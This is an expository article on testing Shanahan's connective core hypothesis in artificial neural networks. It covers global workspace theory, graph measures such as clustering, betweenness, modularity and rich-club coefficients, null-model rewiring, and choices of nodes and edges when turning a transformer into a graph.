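# Measuring hub, small-world and modular structure in artificial neural networks

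## The connective core hypothesis and the parts of a neural network

Murray Shanahan, a computer scientist at Imperial College London, developed the connective core hypothesis in a 2010 book and a 2012 paper to explain how an animal combines abilities located in separate parts of its brain. He treated the brain as a graph, in which the nodes are regions and the edges are the nerve fibres between them. A few nodes, called hubs, have far more edges than the rest or lie on far more of the routes between other nodes. Shanahan proposed that the hubs form a tightly linked set, which receives information from specialised regions and sends it out to the whole brain. An artificial neural network also consists of units and connections, so researchers can ask whether a trained network contains a set of hubs that gathers information from specialised parts and sends it back out.

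### Global workspace theory

The hypothesis grew out of global workspace theory, which Bernard Baars published in 1988 as an account of consciousness. Baars described the mind as "a distributed society of specialists" with one shared working memory, the global workspace. The specialists (for vision, grammar, posture and so on) run in parallel and without awareness. At any moment one item wins a place in the workspace and becomes available to every specialist, which the theory calls conscious access. *Global workspace model of consciousness and its electromagnetic correlates* points out that Baars did not tie his specialists to any particular anatomy. Stanislas Dehaene and Jean-Pierre Changeux later supplied the anatomy. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) describe the workspace as a network of neurons with long fibres, spread through the brain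 but denser in prefrontal, parietal and high-level temporal cortex, that amplifies one representation and shares it across the cortex. They name two signatures. The first is "ignition", a jump in activity to a sustained and widespread state about 250 milliseconds after a stimulus crosses the threshold of awareness, whereas a subliminal stimulus evokes a local wave that dies away. The second is a very small capacity, which is why people absorbed in one task can miss something obvious in front of them.

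### Shanahan's connective core

Dehaene's evidence came mostly from humans, and Shanahan wanted a theory that could also apply to other species, such as crows. In *Brain Dynamics and Connectivity*, an overview of his own work, Shanahan recalls that he therefore based the theory on the structure of the network and the way its activity unfolds. If connections carry information and influence, a brain with a global workspace should have short routes, so that information can get from any region to any other in a few hops. It should have dense local connections, which support specialised modules, and sparser long-range connections between the modules. It should also have hubs where information from all over the brain converges and then spreads out again.

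*The Brain's Connective Core and its Role in Animal Cognition* (Shanahan, 2012) explains why a connective core would be useful. It starts with a crow named Betty, who bent a straight piece of wire into a hook and used it to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Betty seems to have combined two previously unrelated areas of experience, bending things and fetching food with tools. Shanahan calls a temporary alliance of brain processes like this one a coalition, and asks how a coalition can form between processes that aren't already wired to work together. Connecting all possible partners directly would take far too much wiring. Joining every pair of fifty specialist processes would take 1,225 links, while linking each one to a common centre would take only fifty.

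That centre is the connective core, which he defines as a small set of hubs that are topologically central to the whole network and richly connected to each other. He assigns it three functions. First, it broadcasts information. When the sight of the wire reaches the core, the core activates every process that might use a wire. Second, it couples processes, so that any two can influence each other through it. Third, it makes coalitions of processes compete, because its bandwidth is limited and the coalition that drives its activity shuts out the others.

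Shanahan, Bingman and colleagues (2013) tested the idea outside mammals in *Large-scale network organization in the avian forebrain*. They turned four decades of tracing studies into a graph of the pigeon forebrain, with 52 regions and 344 connections. The graph had modules, short paths between regions, and five hubs linking the modules. They called these hubs the pigeon's connective core, which includes a region that works like the mammalian prefrontal cortex and another in the hippocampal formation.

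Shanahan holds that the core needs suitable dynamics as well as the right wiring. A coalition has to form, dominate the brain briefly, then break up and give way to another. He calls these passing states metastable, and he suspects that synchronised rhythms hold each coalition together. In a 2010 simulation, he produced metastable coalitions from oscillators wired as a modular network with short routes. That model had no connective core, so such coalitions do not by themselves prove that a core exists. Shanahan also says that a connective core is "no guarantee of cognitive sophistication", and he allows that evolution may first have favoured the arrangement because it saved space and energy on wiring.

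Shanahan argues that one brain region can influence another directly only if a fibre joins them, so the brain's wiring is good evidence of how information flows. On the internet, packets of a single message can travel by different routes, and a map of the cables therefore reveals little about who is communicating with whom. Whether an artificial network resembles the brain or the internet in this respect depends on its design.

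### Five tests for a connective core

The following five criteria are one way to turn Shanahan's description into tests for artificial networks. He did not list criteria for such networks, and other readings are possible.

1. The hubs exceed chance. Every graph has a best-connected node, so the candidates must stand out against a random graph with the same number of nodes and edges. Counting edges is not always the right way to find them. Shanahan and Wildie (2012), in *Knotty-Centrality*, drew a network in which one central module joins all the others: its nodes have no more edges than usual, yet every route between two outer modules runs through it. They found a real case in the power grid of the western United States. Four linked nodes, with only four to seven edges each, accounted for about 4.7% of the betweenness (a count of the shortest routes that pass through a node) in a grid of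 4,941 nodes. A search for high degree alone would have missed them.

2. The hubs connect to each other. Two nodes with many edges will often share one by luck, so the fair comparison is a random graph in which every node keeps its own number of edges. A set of high-degree nodes that beats this comparison is a rich club. The pigeon passes only in part, since three of its five hubs form a rich club and the other two have too few links to those three. Shanahan and colleagues kept all five in the core anyway, which makes this test stricter than their own practice.

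3. The hubs join different modules. A hub can have a great many edges that all stay inside one module, in which case it serves that module and no other. The core needs connector hubs, whose edges spread over several modules. The test also presupposes that the network has modules, preferably ones that do different work.

4. The hubs carry content that varies with the input, both inward and outward. A node may have thousands of edges and still transmit nothing, if its value is the same whatever the network is processing. Direction matters as well. Deco, Vidaurre and Kringelbach (2021), in *Revisiting the global workspace orchestrating the hierarchical organization of the human brain*, measured it in scans of 1,003 people, at rest and during seven tasks. For each pair of regions they estimated how much the past of one helps to predict the future of the other, beyond what the other's own past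 already predicts. They then looked for a densely linked set of regions with the highest inward flow and the lowest outward flow, and identified the workspace with the regions that belonged to this set in every condition. That is a good criterion for a place where information gathers. It is a poor one for broadcast, and a connective core has to do both.

5. Damage to the hubs does disproportionate harm. The comparison here is with the removal of equally many other parts. Deco and colleagues did this in a computer model fitted to their scans, "lesioning" regions inside and outside the set, and concluded that the set is causally important. The kind of harm is as informative as the amount. Cutting the power supply stops a computer completely, but the power supply is not where its programs exchange data. Loss of a connective core should hurt most where a task combines several specialists, and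 least where one specialist can manage alone.

Passing any one test means little without passing the others. Even together, the five tests don't check for winner-takes-all competition or for coalitions that form and dissolve, so a network could pass them all and still lack dynamics that Shanahan considered essential.

### Neurons, weights and training

The basic unit of an artificial neural network is the neuron, which takes a set of numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and puts the sum through a simple nonlinear function (a common one replaces every negative sum with zero). The result is the neuron's activation. Neurons are arranged in layers, and in the simplest networks each layer takes the activations of the layer before as its input. A weight is therefore the strength of the connection between two neurons. If the weight is large and positive, activity in the first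 neuron raises the second neuron's sum; if it is negative, activity lowers the sum; and if it is near zero, the connection has little effect.

A network's weights start as random numbers and change during training. The network processes a batch of examples, and an algorithm measures the error in its output and calculates which small change to each weight would reduce that error. The algorithm makes all these changes at once and goes on to the next batch. After training, the weights stay fixed, while the activations still differ from one input to the next. A researcher can therefore build one graph from the weights and another from the activations. The weights can show whether hubs exist, connect to each other and join modules. Finding out what passes through the hubs on a given input requires the activations, and testing the effects of damage requires removing part of the network and running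 it again.

### Inside a transformer

Nearly all large language models are transformers. A transformer receives text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and its basic task is to predict the next token. At each token's position it keeps a long list of numbers called the residual stream. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), a study by Gurnee and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, describes this list as a shared memory that every layer reads from and writes to. At the first layer, the list encodes little more than the token's identity. After the last layer, one fixed multiplication turns the list into a score for every token that could come next.

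Each layer contains two kinds of component. Attention heads move information between positions. From the residual stream at each position a head computes three shorter vectors: a query, a key and a value. The query expresses what the head is looking for at that position, the key what a position has to offer, and the value what the head will copy from it. The head compares the query at position i with the key at every position j up to and including i, and converts the results into shares of attention:

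aᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ·kⱼ / √d) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ·kₘ / √d)

Here d is the dimension of the query and key vectors, and m runs over the same positions as j. The head averages the values using these shares as weights, transforms the result, and adds it to the residual stream at position i. The shares always sum to one, even when no position contains relevant information.

The other component is the feed-forward block, usually called the MLP (for multilayer perceptron). It processes each position separately, so it moves no information between them. It has a wide layer of neurons, each with one set of weights for reading from the residual stream and another for adding to it. Researchers who refer to "neurons" in a language model normally mean these.

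Rahbar (2026), in *The Ignition Index*, writes the work of a whole layer as a sum, in which x is the residual stream before the layer and x′ the residual stream after it:

x′ = x + Attention(x) + MLP(x)

The formula is slightly simplified, because in GPT-2 and many other models the MLP reads the stream after the attention heads have added to it. The plus signs matter because they show that each layer adds to what earlier layers wrote instead of replacing it. Whatever one component adds stays available to all later components unless something cancels it.

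GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model that researchers still study because it is easy to handle, has 12 layers and 124 million weights. It has 144 attention heads, 36,864 MLP neurons and a residual stream of 768 numbers per position. A graph of its heads has about three times as many nodes as the pigeon's, and a graph of its neurons has about seven hundred times as many. The head and neuron graphs may differ in structure. Current models are much larger.

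### Why the wiring diagram is not enough

Shanahan's comparison with the internet becomes a difficulty here, because any component of a transformer can influence any component in a later layer through the residual stream, and engineers build this in before training. The residual stream does take in information from everywhere and make it available everywhere, as a connective core would. But an untrained transformer with random weights has the same stream, so calling it the core would mean that every transformer has one, whatever it has learned. The tests would also have nothing to identify, because the stream is a common channel and not a set of hubs among other nodes. It is more interesting to ask whether training turns some heads, neurons or channels of the stream into hubs that others depend on.

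There is already evidence that language models contain something like a workspace. Gurnee and colleagues searched the residual stream of Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5 for directions (fixed patterns across the stream's numbers) that, averaged over a thousand prompts, make the model more likely to say a particular word at that point or later. They call the contents expressed in these directions the J-space. It explains less than a tenth of the variance in the model's activations and acts like a workspace in a band of middle layers. Suppressing its most active directions caused selective harm, as losing a workspace should. The model could still classify sentiment and answer multiple-choice questions, but its accuracy on questions that need two linked steps of reasoning fell sharply.

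Gurnee and colleagues also found parts of the network that favour these directions. In the middle layers, MLP blocks amplified them up to about ten times as strongly as random directions, and a small group of attention heads relayed them from one position to another. When the researchers switched off the 1% of heads that most favoured these directions, the rate at which the model could report a concept planted in its activations fell from 0.54 to 0.09. Switching off the same number of random heads in the same layers did not reduce it. The model's top choice of next token changed at only 5% of positions, compared with 2% for the random heads.

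None of this amounts to a connective core in Shanahan's sense. Gurnee and colleagues say they have no evidence of clearly separate modules outside the J-space, and a connector hub needs modules to connect. The broadcast they describe runs forward through the layers in a single pass, with no loops to sustain a coalition. The model loops only in the loose sense that its output becomes part of its next input, and it does nothing when no input arrives. *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning* (Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues, 2026), which Shanahan co-authored, examines the workspace differently, through information that components carry together but not individually.

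Dehaene and Naccache note that their theory predicts dedicated workspace neurons in the brain, with long fibres and characteristic locations, whereas the J-space is spread over ordinary units that also carry other content. They regard this difference as an implementation detail, largely irrelevant to whether machines can process information consciously, but it is the one that matters most for graph analysis. A graph whose nodes are single neurons could entirely miss a workspace spread out in this way, while a graph of attention heads might still detect the few heads that relay it.

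## How the graph measures are computed and tested against random graphs

Three of the five tests for a connective core need only a graph: whether the hubs exceed what chance would produce, whether they connect to each other, and whether they join different modules. For each test, a researcher computes a number from the real graph and compares it with the same number from random graphs. Choosing the type of random graph is harder than computing the number, and a different choice can reverse the result.

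### The measures on an eight-node graph

A graph of eight nodes is small enough to work through by hand. This example has two groups of four nodes, with an edge between every pair of nodes in the same group and one edge between node A in the first group and node B in the second. Each group contains six edges, so the graph has 13.

The degree kᵢ of a node is the number of its edges. A and B have degree 4 and the other six nodes have degree 3, so the average degree is 3.25. In a weighted graph, the strength of a node is the sum of its edge weights, sᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ. Here every weight is 1, so strength equals degree. Edges join 13 of the 28 possible pairs of nodes, so the density of the graph is 13/28, or 0.46.

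The clustering coefficient of a node is the share of pairs of its neighbours that also have an edge between them. If eᵢ is the number of edges among the neighbours of node i, then

Cᵢ = 2eᵢ / (kᵢ(kᵢ − 1))

Each of the six ordinary nodes has three neighbours that all connect to one another, so its coefficient is 1. A has four neighbours, which form six pairs. B connects to none of A's other neighbours, so only the three pairs inside A's group have an edge, and A's coefficient is 3/6, or 0.5. B's coefficient is also 0.5. The mean over all eight nodes, C, is 0.875.

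Path length is the average distance between two nodes, where the distance dᵢⱼ is the number of edges on the shortest route from i to j. For a graph of N nodes,

L = Σᵢ≠ⱼ dᵢⱼ / (N(N − 1))

Thirteen pairs are one step apart. Six pairs are two steps apart (A and the three ordinary nodes of B's group, and B and the three of A's). The remaining nine pairs are three steps apart. The distances add up to 13 + 12 + 27 = 52, and 52/28 is 1.86. Global efficiency averages the inverse of each distance instead:

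E = Σᵢ≠ⱼ (1/dᵢⱼ) / (N(N − 1))

The efficiency here is (13 + 3 + 3)/28, or 0.68. Efficiency is the safer measure when a graph may be disconnected, because two nodes with no path between them add zero to the efficiency but make the average path length infinite and therefore useless.

Betweenness counts the shortest routes that run through a node. If gⱼₖ is the number of shortest routes between j and k, and gⱼₖ(i) is the number of those that pass through i, then

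bᵢ = Σⱼ<ₖ gⱼₖ(i) / gⱼₖ

Every route from A's three companions to the four nodes of the other group passes through A, so A has a betweenness of 12 out of a possible 21. B has the same score, and the other six nodes score zero. Degree hardly distinguishes A and B, which have a degree of 4, from the other nodes, which have a degree of 3. Betweenness distinguishes them clearly, as it did the four modest-looking nodes that Shanahan and Wildie found in the American power grid.

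Modularity, Q, describes a division of the graph into groups. For each group c it takes the share of all m edges that lie inside the group and subtracts the share expected by chance, given the total degree K_c of the group's nodes:

Q = Σ_c [ m_c/m − (K_c/2m)² ]

In the example, each group contributes 6/13 − (13/26)², so Q is 0.42. This is the difference between the 92% of edges that lie inside a group and the 50% expected by chance. In practice nobody knows the modules beforehand, so an algorithm searches for the division with the highest Q. Such a search finds a division with positive Q even in a random graph, so a positive Q alone does not prove that a network has modules.

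Once the modules are known, the participation coefficient measures how widely a node spreads its edges over them. *The modular organization of human anatomical brain networks* (2016) gives the usual formula, where kᵢc is the number of edges from node i to module c:

Pᵢ = 1 − Σ_c (kᵢc/kᵢ)²

A has three edges in its own module and one in the other, so P = 1 − (9/16 + 1/16) = 0.375. The highest possible value with two modules is 0.5. The six ordinary nodes score 0. *Hierarchical modularity in human brain functional networks* (2010) uses a common rule for identifying connector hubs. The node's P must be between 0.30 and 0.75, and its number of edges inside its own module must be more than 2.5 standard deviations above that module's average. A meets the first condition but not the second, because all four nodes in its group have exactly three edges there. The rule therefore doesn't count A as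 a hub, although every route out of its group runs through it. The coefficient is also biased, because it depends partly on how dense the node's own module is, according to *Community detection in network neuroscience* (2020).

The rich-club coefficient is the density of edges among the nodes whose degree exceeds some threshold k. With N_>k such nodes and E_>k edges among them,

φ(k) = 2E_>k / (N_>k(N_>k − 1))

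Only A and B have a degree above 3, and they share an edge, so φ(3) = 1, the highest possible value. With only one possible edge between two nodes, the coefficient had to be either 0 or 1. Whether a value of 1 is evidence of a rich club depends on how often A and B would share an edge by chance.

### Equal density and small worlds

A null model is a recipe for random graphs that keeps some properties of the real graph and randomises the rest. The simplest one keeps the number of nodes and edges and places the edges at random. *A Structural Analysis of Population Graphs* (2025) gives the values to expect: clustering equal to the density p, and a path length of roughly ln N / ln(p(N − 1)). For the eight-node graph these come to 0.46 and 1.76, although the second formula is meant for much larger graphs. The small-world index combines the two comparisons:

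σ = (C/C_null) / (L/L_null)

The example has about 1.9 times the clustering of an equally dense random graph and paths about 5% longer, so σ is about 1.8. Researchers usually call a graph small-world when σ exceeds 1. *Harnessing cortical geometry, wiring, and function as inductive biases* (2026) follows this convention, dividing clustering and path length by their averages over 1,000 random graphs. The threshold is low enough that two cliques joined by a single bridge easily exceed it.

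The following three papers define the small-world index differently, so their values can't be compared with one another. Huang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Looking Inside LLMs*, study attention heads in language models and multiply C/C_null by E/E_null, using efficiency in place of path length. *Topological insulators on complex networks* (2026) uses ω = L_null/L − C/C_regular, which compares clustering with that of a regular lattice and is close to zero for a small-world graph. *Self-regulated emergence of heavy-tailed weight distributions in evolving complex network architectures* (2025) multiplies clustering by efficiency and uses no random graph.

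The standard artificial small-world network is the Watts–Strogatz graph, which Duncan Watts and Steven Strogatz introduced in 1998. It starts as a ring in which each node has edges to its nearest neighbours, so clustering is high and paths are long. Each edge then has a fixed probability of having one end moved to a random node. At a probability of zero the ring is unchanged, and at a probability of one the graph is close to random. In between, a few long-range shortcuts shorten paths sharply while most triangles remain, which keeps clustering high. The graph makes a good control because its small-world structure doesn't come from evolution or learning.

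### Degree-preserving rewiring

Edges placed purely at random give all nodes similar degrees, so an equal-density null model contains almost no hubs. A real graph with hubs will differ from it in many respects, and the hubs alone may account for all of them. The usual remedy is to let every node keep its own degree and randomise everything else:

1. Pick two edges at random, say a–b and c–d.
2. Replace them with a–d and c–b. Each of the four nodes has lost one edge and gained one.
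3. Cancel the swap if it would join a node to itself or duplicate an existing edge.
4. Repeat until little of the original wiring is left.
5. Compute the measure on the result. Make many such graphs, often a thousand, and count how many match or exceed the real value. Their share is the p-value.

In the eight-node graph, one swap between an edge in the first group and an edge in the second, neither touching A or B, lowers mean clustering from 0.875 to 0.42. Path length falls from 1.86 to 1.64, and the Q of the original two groups falls from 0.42 to 0.27. The rich-club coefficient remains 1 because the edge between A and B is still there.

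A larger graph needs many swaps. *A Drosophila Whole-Connectome Network Can Learn Human-Designed Cognitive Tasks* (2026) made five swaps per edge in a map of the fruit fly's brain, which replaced nearly all of the edges. Dhiman (2026), in *Topological Sensitivity in Connectome-Constrained Neural Networks*, made only 0.17 swaps per edge. Each swap changes two edges, so at least two thirds of the original edges remained.

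Dhiman's study is still a useful warning about controls. It used the wiring of the fly's visual system, with 45,669 nodes and about 1.5 million connections, as an artificial network that learned to report the direction of a moving edge. After five training steps, the fly network had an error of 0.514, against 0.698 for an equally dense random graph, but both had started from weights already trained on the fly's wiring. When both started from the same untrained weights, the gap in error vanished. The fly network still had slightly lower activity than the random graph, but not lower than the degree-preserving graphs. This activity result is weaker evidence because the degree-preserving graphs shared most of their edges with the fly network and so should behave like it. The error result doesn't have this problem because it doesn't depend on edge swaps.

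Random graphs can preserve other properties besides degrees. *A frozen rate operator from the complete larval connectome* (2026) sorts the neurons of a fly larva into 18 classes and swaps two edges only if their source neurons share a class and their target neurons share a class, so the number of connections from one class to another stays the same. A layered artificial network needs a similar restriction, with layers as the classes. Without it, the random graphs would contain connections that the architecture forbids, and some of the difference between the real and random graphs would come from the engineers' design instead of training.

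### When is a rich club real?

The question about A and B now has an exact answer. There are 15,740 different ways to wire eight labelled nodes so that A and B have degree 4 and the others degree 3. In 11,060 of them A and B share an edge. The average rich-club coefficient of the random graphs is therefore 0.70, and dividing the real value by it gives the normalised coefficient:

ρ(k) = φ(k) / φ_null(k)

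The ratio is 1/0.70 = 1.42. About 70% of random graphs with these degrees would have a value just as high, although researchers often treat any value above 1 as a sign of a rich club. With only two hubs, the test cannot detect one.

Larger groups of hubs have the same problem in a milder form. Colizza, Flammini and colleagues (2006), in *Detecting rich-club ordering in complex networks*, showed that the raw rich-club coefficient rises with degree even in a random graph. After dividing the coefficient by its value in rewired graphs, they found a rich club in a network of co-authoring scientists but not in a map of the Internet, where earlier work had reported one.

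Muscoloni and Cannistraci (2017), in *Rich-clubness test*, reached the opposite conclusion about the same Internet map. Its best-connected nodes are all linked to each other, but they have so many edges that rewiring with the same degrees leaves them nearly as densely linked. The ratio is therefore close to 1, and the standard test detects no rich club. Muscoloni and Cannistraci changed the rewiring so that a swap tends to pair an edge between two hubs with an edge between two low-degree nodes, which removes links between hubs. They also subtracted the random value instead of dividing by it, and based a single p-value on the largest difference at any threshold. With this test, the Internet had a significant rich club (p < 0.001), but a network of yeast proteins did not (p = 0.36).

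Both tests are sound, but they detect different things. The standard test detects organisation beyond what the degrees dictate. The revised test detects a dense group of hubs whatever its cause, but its null model is built to contain few such groups. A connective core could function even if its degrees made its links inevitable, so a negative result on the standard test does not rule one out. Such a result does mean that the hubs' degrees are enough to explain the links between them.

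Rewiring fails in a very dense graph. If every pair of nodes has an edge, no swap is possible, so the "random" graph is identical to the original and ρ is always 1. Zlatic, Bianconi and colleagues (2008), in *On the rich-club effect in dense and weighted networks*, found a similar problem in world trade, where about half of all possible links between countries exist and the usual ratio stays close to 1. Their solution treats every edge as weighted and lets a swap add weight to an existing edge. A complete graph of four nodes then has a ρ of 1.36 instead of 1. In a standard neural network, every neuron in one layer connects to every neuron in the next, so the same problem arises unless the researcher uses the weights or first discards the weak connections.

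A rich club can have more internal edges than expected by chance and still have few of them. Ramirez, Barjuan and Serrano (2026), in *How Rich is the Rich-Club?*, therefore add an enrichment coefficient, which is the average number of edges that club members have with each other divided by the average degree in the whole graph. For A and B it is 1/3.25, or 0.31, so they have fewer edges with each other than an average node has in total. Real power grids and road networks tend to have a rich club without enrichment, and citation networks have both. Ramirez and colleagues deleted all edges among the best-connected tenth of nodes and calculated how much more contagious an infection would then have to be to spread. The threshold rose by about 78% in networks with both properties and by only 16% in those with a rich club alone. Since a connective core is supposed to spread information, enrichment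 seems at least as relevant to it as the rich-club coefficient.

Rich-club results can also differ between incoming and outgoing connections. Smith, Hacker and colleagues (2026), in *Higher-Order Rich Clubs and Configuration Models on General Directed Hypergraphs*, tested the wiring of a roundworm, a fly larva and part of a mouse's visual cortex. In all three, the neurons with many incoming connections formed a rich club, but those with many outgoing connections did not. A core has to both gather information and send it out, so a test on total degree could fail to show that a candidate does only one of these.

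### What to do with the weights

Trained networks have weighted connections, so a null model needs a rule for randomizing the weights. One popular rule, the weighted configuration model, treats a weight of 5 as five separate edges, then cuts all the edges and joins the loose ends at random. Each node keeps its strength, the total weight of its connections. Silva, Kojaku and colleagues (2025) found in *Scale invariance and statistical significance in complex weighted networks* that the p-values this produces depend on the unit of measurement. If trade is recorded in dollars instead of thousands of dollars, the model has a thousand times as many edges, and the random fluctuations largely average out. Multiplying all the weights by A narrows the spread of the random values by a factor of √A, so a small enough unit makes any result significant. This rule is a poor choice for neural networks because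 their weights have no natural unit.

Silva and colleagues recommend first randomising the edges while keeping each node's degree, then drawing a new weight for each edge from an exponential distribution with mean m·sᵢsⱼ / (W·kᵢkⱼ), where W is the total weight in the graph. An edge between two strong nodes will then tend to be strong, and changing the unit of weight no longer affects the outcome.

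Another approach leaves every edge in place and shuffles only the weights. Opsahl, Colizza and colleagues (2008), in *Prominence and control*, used it to test whether the strongest edges tend to connect hubs to each other. They added up the weights on the edges among the hubs and divided by the total weight of the same number of strongest edges anywhere in the network. They compared this ratio with its value after the shuffle. Among American airports, the hubs had only slightly more routes to each other than chance predicts, but those routes were exceptionally busy. Scientists with many co-authors were unusually likely to work with each other, but no more intensively than chance predicts. In an online network of students, the most sociable members were poorly connected to each other, but the links they did have were unusually strong.

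### Separating wiring from weight placement

*Is Newborn Wiring Special?* (Bertamini, Calamita and colleagues, 2026) shows how much can go wrong when a study mixes the effects of connections and weights. It examines reservoir computing, in which a recurrent network (one with loops) keeps its weights fixed and training adjusts only a final layer that reads its activity. Earlier studies had used maps of human brain wiring as the fixed network and found that they outperformed rewired copies, which suggested that the brain's wiring is special. But rewiring a weighted graph changes both which nodes have an edge and which edge carries which weight.

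To separate them, let s be the score of the real network, and let μ and SD be the mean and standard deviation of the scores of its rewired copies. Let s̄ be the average score of the real wiring after its weights have been dealt out again by the null model's own rule. Then

(s − μ)/SD = (s̄ − μ)/SD + (s − s̄)/SD

The left side of the equation is the advantage that earlier studies reported. The first term on the right is the effect of wiring, because both s̄ and μ come from graphs with reassigned weights. The second term is the effect of weight placement, because s and s̄ come from the same wiring. The equation only adds and subtracts s̄, but estimating s̄ from a single reassignment introduces noise of about one standard deviation, as large as many of the effects being measured. Bertamini and colleagues therefore average over at least 25 reassignments.

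They applied this to 200 adult brains, each mapped as 83 regions, on a standard task that requires the network to reproduce the output of a nonlinear system. Weight placement accounted for between 28% and 75% of the reported advantage, depending on how the null model assigned the weights:

| How the rewired copies receive their weights | Share of the advantage due to weight placement | Wiring effect that remains (in SDs) |
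|---|---|---|
| At random | 28% | 0.70 |
| By a search that keeps each node's strength almost unchanged | 56% | 1.31 |
| Largest weights to edges between the strongest nodes | 75% | 2.63 |

The last row has the largest wiring effect but is the least trustworthy. Its copies perform badly because placing the heavy weights on edges between hubs weakens the rest of the network once the software has rescaled it. The percentages also vary with the settings of the reservoir. In a further check on 20 of the brains, the percentage ranged from 5% to 33% for random assignment and from 3% to 91% for the strength-preserving search. A wiring effect remained in nearly every case, but in five adult brains, a stronger penalty on large weights in the final layer reduced it from 1.10 to 0.04 when the null model assigned weights at random.

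Bertamini and colleagues then asked whether the remaining effect was peculiar to brains. They used scans of newborns, whose wiring effect was larger (2.28 on average across 524 infants, with randomly assigned weights), and built Watts–Strogatz graphs that matched five of these brains in number of nodes and edges, weights and node strengths. The artificial graphs outperformed the brains by 0.89 standard deviations when measured against rewired copies with random weights, but the two were indistinguishable when measured against the strength-preserving copies. The comparison used only five templates, and the Watts–Strogatz graphs had much more even degrees than the brains, which probably improved their results. Even so, graphs with no biology in their wiring matched the newborn brains. Moving more of these graphs' edges at random until σ fell from above 1.9 to below 1.3 cut the wiring effect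 from 3.18 to 0.08, so high clustering with short paths does appear to be what helps.

That experiment changed clustering directly, which is more reliable than comparing σ across existing networks. Among the 524 newborns, σ correlated with the wiring effect at r = 0.45, but the plain ratio C/L, which uses no null model, did not (r = 0.01). The unevenness of the degrees also correlated with the wiring effect (r = −0.40), and controlling for unevenness reduced the correlation between σ and the wiring effect to 0.25. C_null and L_null come from graphs that keep the real degrees, so they change whenever the degrees do, and they can account for most of the variation in σ among graphs of one size and density. If one trained network has a higher σ than another, the cause may therefore be more even degrees rather than more clustering. Readers can tell only if the study also reports C, L and their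 null values separately.

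## Turning a trained transformer into a graph

All the measures described so far require a graph, so a researcher must first turn the transformer into one by deciding which parts of the model are nodes, what counts as an edge, and how strong a connection must be to be included. The same model can yield a graph with prominent hubs or one with none, depending on these decisions.

The nodes can be the neurons, the attention heads together with the MLP blocks, or the individual numbers in the residual stream, called channels. In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer has many alternative MLP blocks (the experts), and a small router selects a few of them for each token. The experts can then be the nodes. The nodes can also be the tokens of a text, in which case the graph describes the model's representation of that one passage. Finally, researchers can train a second network to redescribe the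 model's activity as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once, and use these sparse features as nodes.

An edge can be a weight, a share of attention, or a correlation between the activity of two nodes. It can be a causal influence, which a researcher measures by altering one component and observing what changes elsewhere. Or it can be an attribution, an estimate of how much one node contributed to another on a particular input. These are the common combinations:

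| Nodes | Edges | What the graph can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | Weights | Which connections are strong after training | Whether any input makes use of them |
| Neurons | Correlation | Groups that are active together | Whether one neuron influences another |
| Residual-stream channels | Weights into and out of the channel | Channels that many components read or write | Whether a channel means anything by itself |
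| Sparse features | Attribution | How features combined to produce one output | Why the attention heads attended where they did |
| Heads and MLP blocks | Causal influence | Connections that a task depends on | Connections that only other tasks need |
| Experts | Correlation (how often the router picks both) | Experts that work on the same tokens | Whether they exchange information |
| Tokens | Attention | Which positions a head reads from | How much content the head copies from them |
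| Tokens | Similarity of their vectors | Which tokens the model represents alike | Any movement of information |

The limit in the attribution row comes from the method. An attribution graph describes a simplified substitute for the model, built for one prompt, with attention fixed at its values on that prompt (*Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting*, 2025).

Correlation and similarity take little compute to measure, but they are weak evidence for a connective core. Two heads that both respond to question marks will be correlated even if neither reads anything the other writes. Huang and colleagues build their head graphs from correlations of this kind. They average each head's query vectors over the model's generated answer to a question, then link two heads if their averages vary together across questions. Such a graph can reveal groups of heads that behave alike,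 but a short path through it doesn't show how a signal travels through the model.

### Channels, neurons and sparse features

In theory, channels are the most doubtful choice of node. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, point out that every component reads from and writes to the residual stream through a matrix. One could therefore rotate the whole stream, and all the matrices to match, without changing the model's behaviour. If thousands of neurons read one large value from a single channel, a suitable rotation would spread that value across all the channels and remove the hub. In trained models, however, individual channels are special. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* tentatively attributes this to Adam, a widely used training algorithm that rescales the updates for each coordinate separately. A hub channel may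 therefore be a real feature of a trained model and also a by-product of how it was trained.

Neurons don't have this problem, since each one applies its nonlinear function to its own sum and a rotation would change the result. But many neurons respond to several unrelated things. A neuron that responds to both French text and DNA sequences, for example, will have edges to the parts of the network that process each, so it will look like a connector hub even though no information passes between those parts.

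Sparse features are supposed to solve this by giving each concept its own node. They are often obtained with a transcoder, a much wider network trained to imitate an MLP block while using few features at a time. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, examined 13 publicly available transcoders and found that many features nearly duplicate single neurons, with almost the same input and output directions. In the late layers of Google's Gemma models, these "neuron features" made up 6% to 37% of the transcoder's features, depending on model size, but accounted for 58% to 83% of all feature activity. The other features varied more from one training run to the next.

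That variation is a serious problem for graph analysis. The researcher sets the number of nodes by choosing how many features a transcoder has. In dictionaries of 32,000 features, about 9,800 (30%) had a close match in a second dictionary trained from a different random start. In dictionaries of a million, only about 22,000 (2%) had one. A hub that appears in one dictionary but has no counterpart in another is hard to call a property of the model.

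Features are better than neurons at detecting specific phrases. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested this with ordinary two-word phrases. For 76% of them, the best feature responded most strongly to the right phrase, while neurons almost never did. Transcoders also reproduce the MLP's output more accurately. But the model's predictions stayed closer to the original when the researchers kept only the most active neurons and added one trained linear correction than when they used transcoders. Neurons therefore seem the better default when searching for hubs in late layers. Features are worth the extra work for questions about a specific concept or about the early layers, where few features match neurons.

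### Structure that comes with the architecture

In the simplest graph of a neural network, every edge joins neurons in adjacent layers. This graph has no triangles, because three steps of one layer each, up or down, cannot lead back to the starting layer. Its clustering coefficient is therefore zero, whatever the network has learned. Random graphs with the same layer constraint also have zero clustering, so the ratio C/C_null is undefined (0/0). Relational graphs, in which each node stands for a group of neurons in every layer, avoid this problem.

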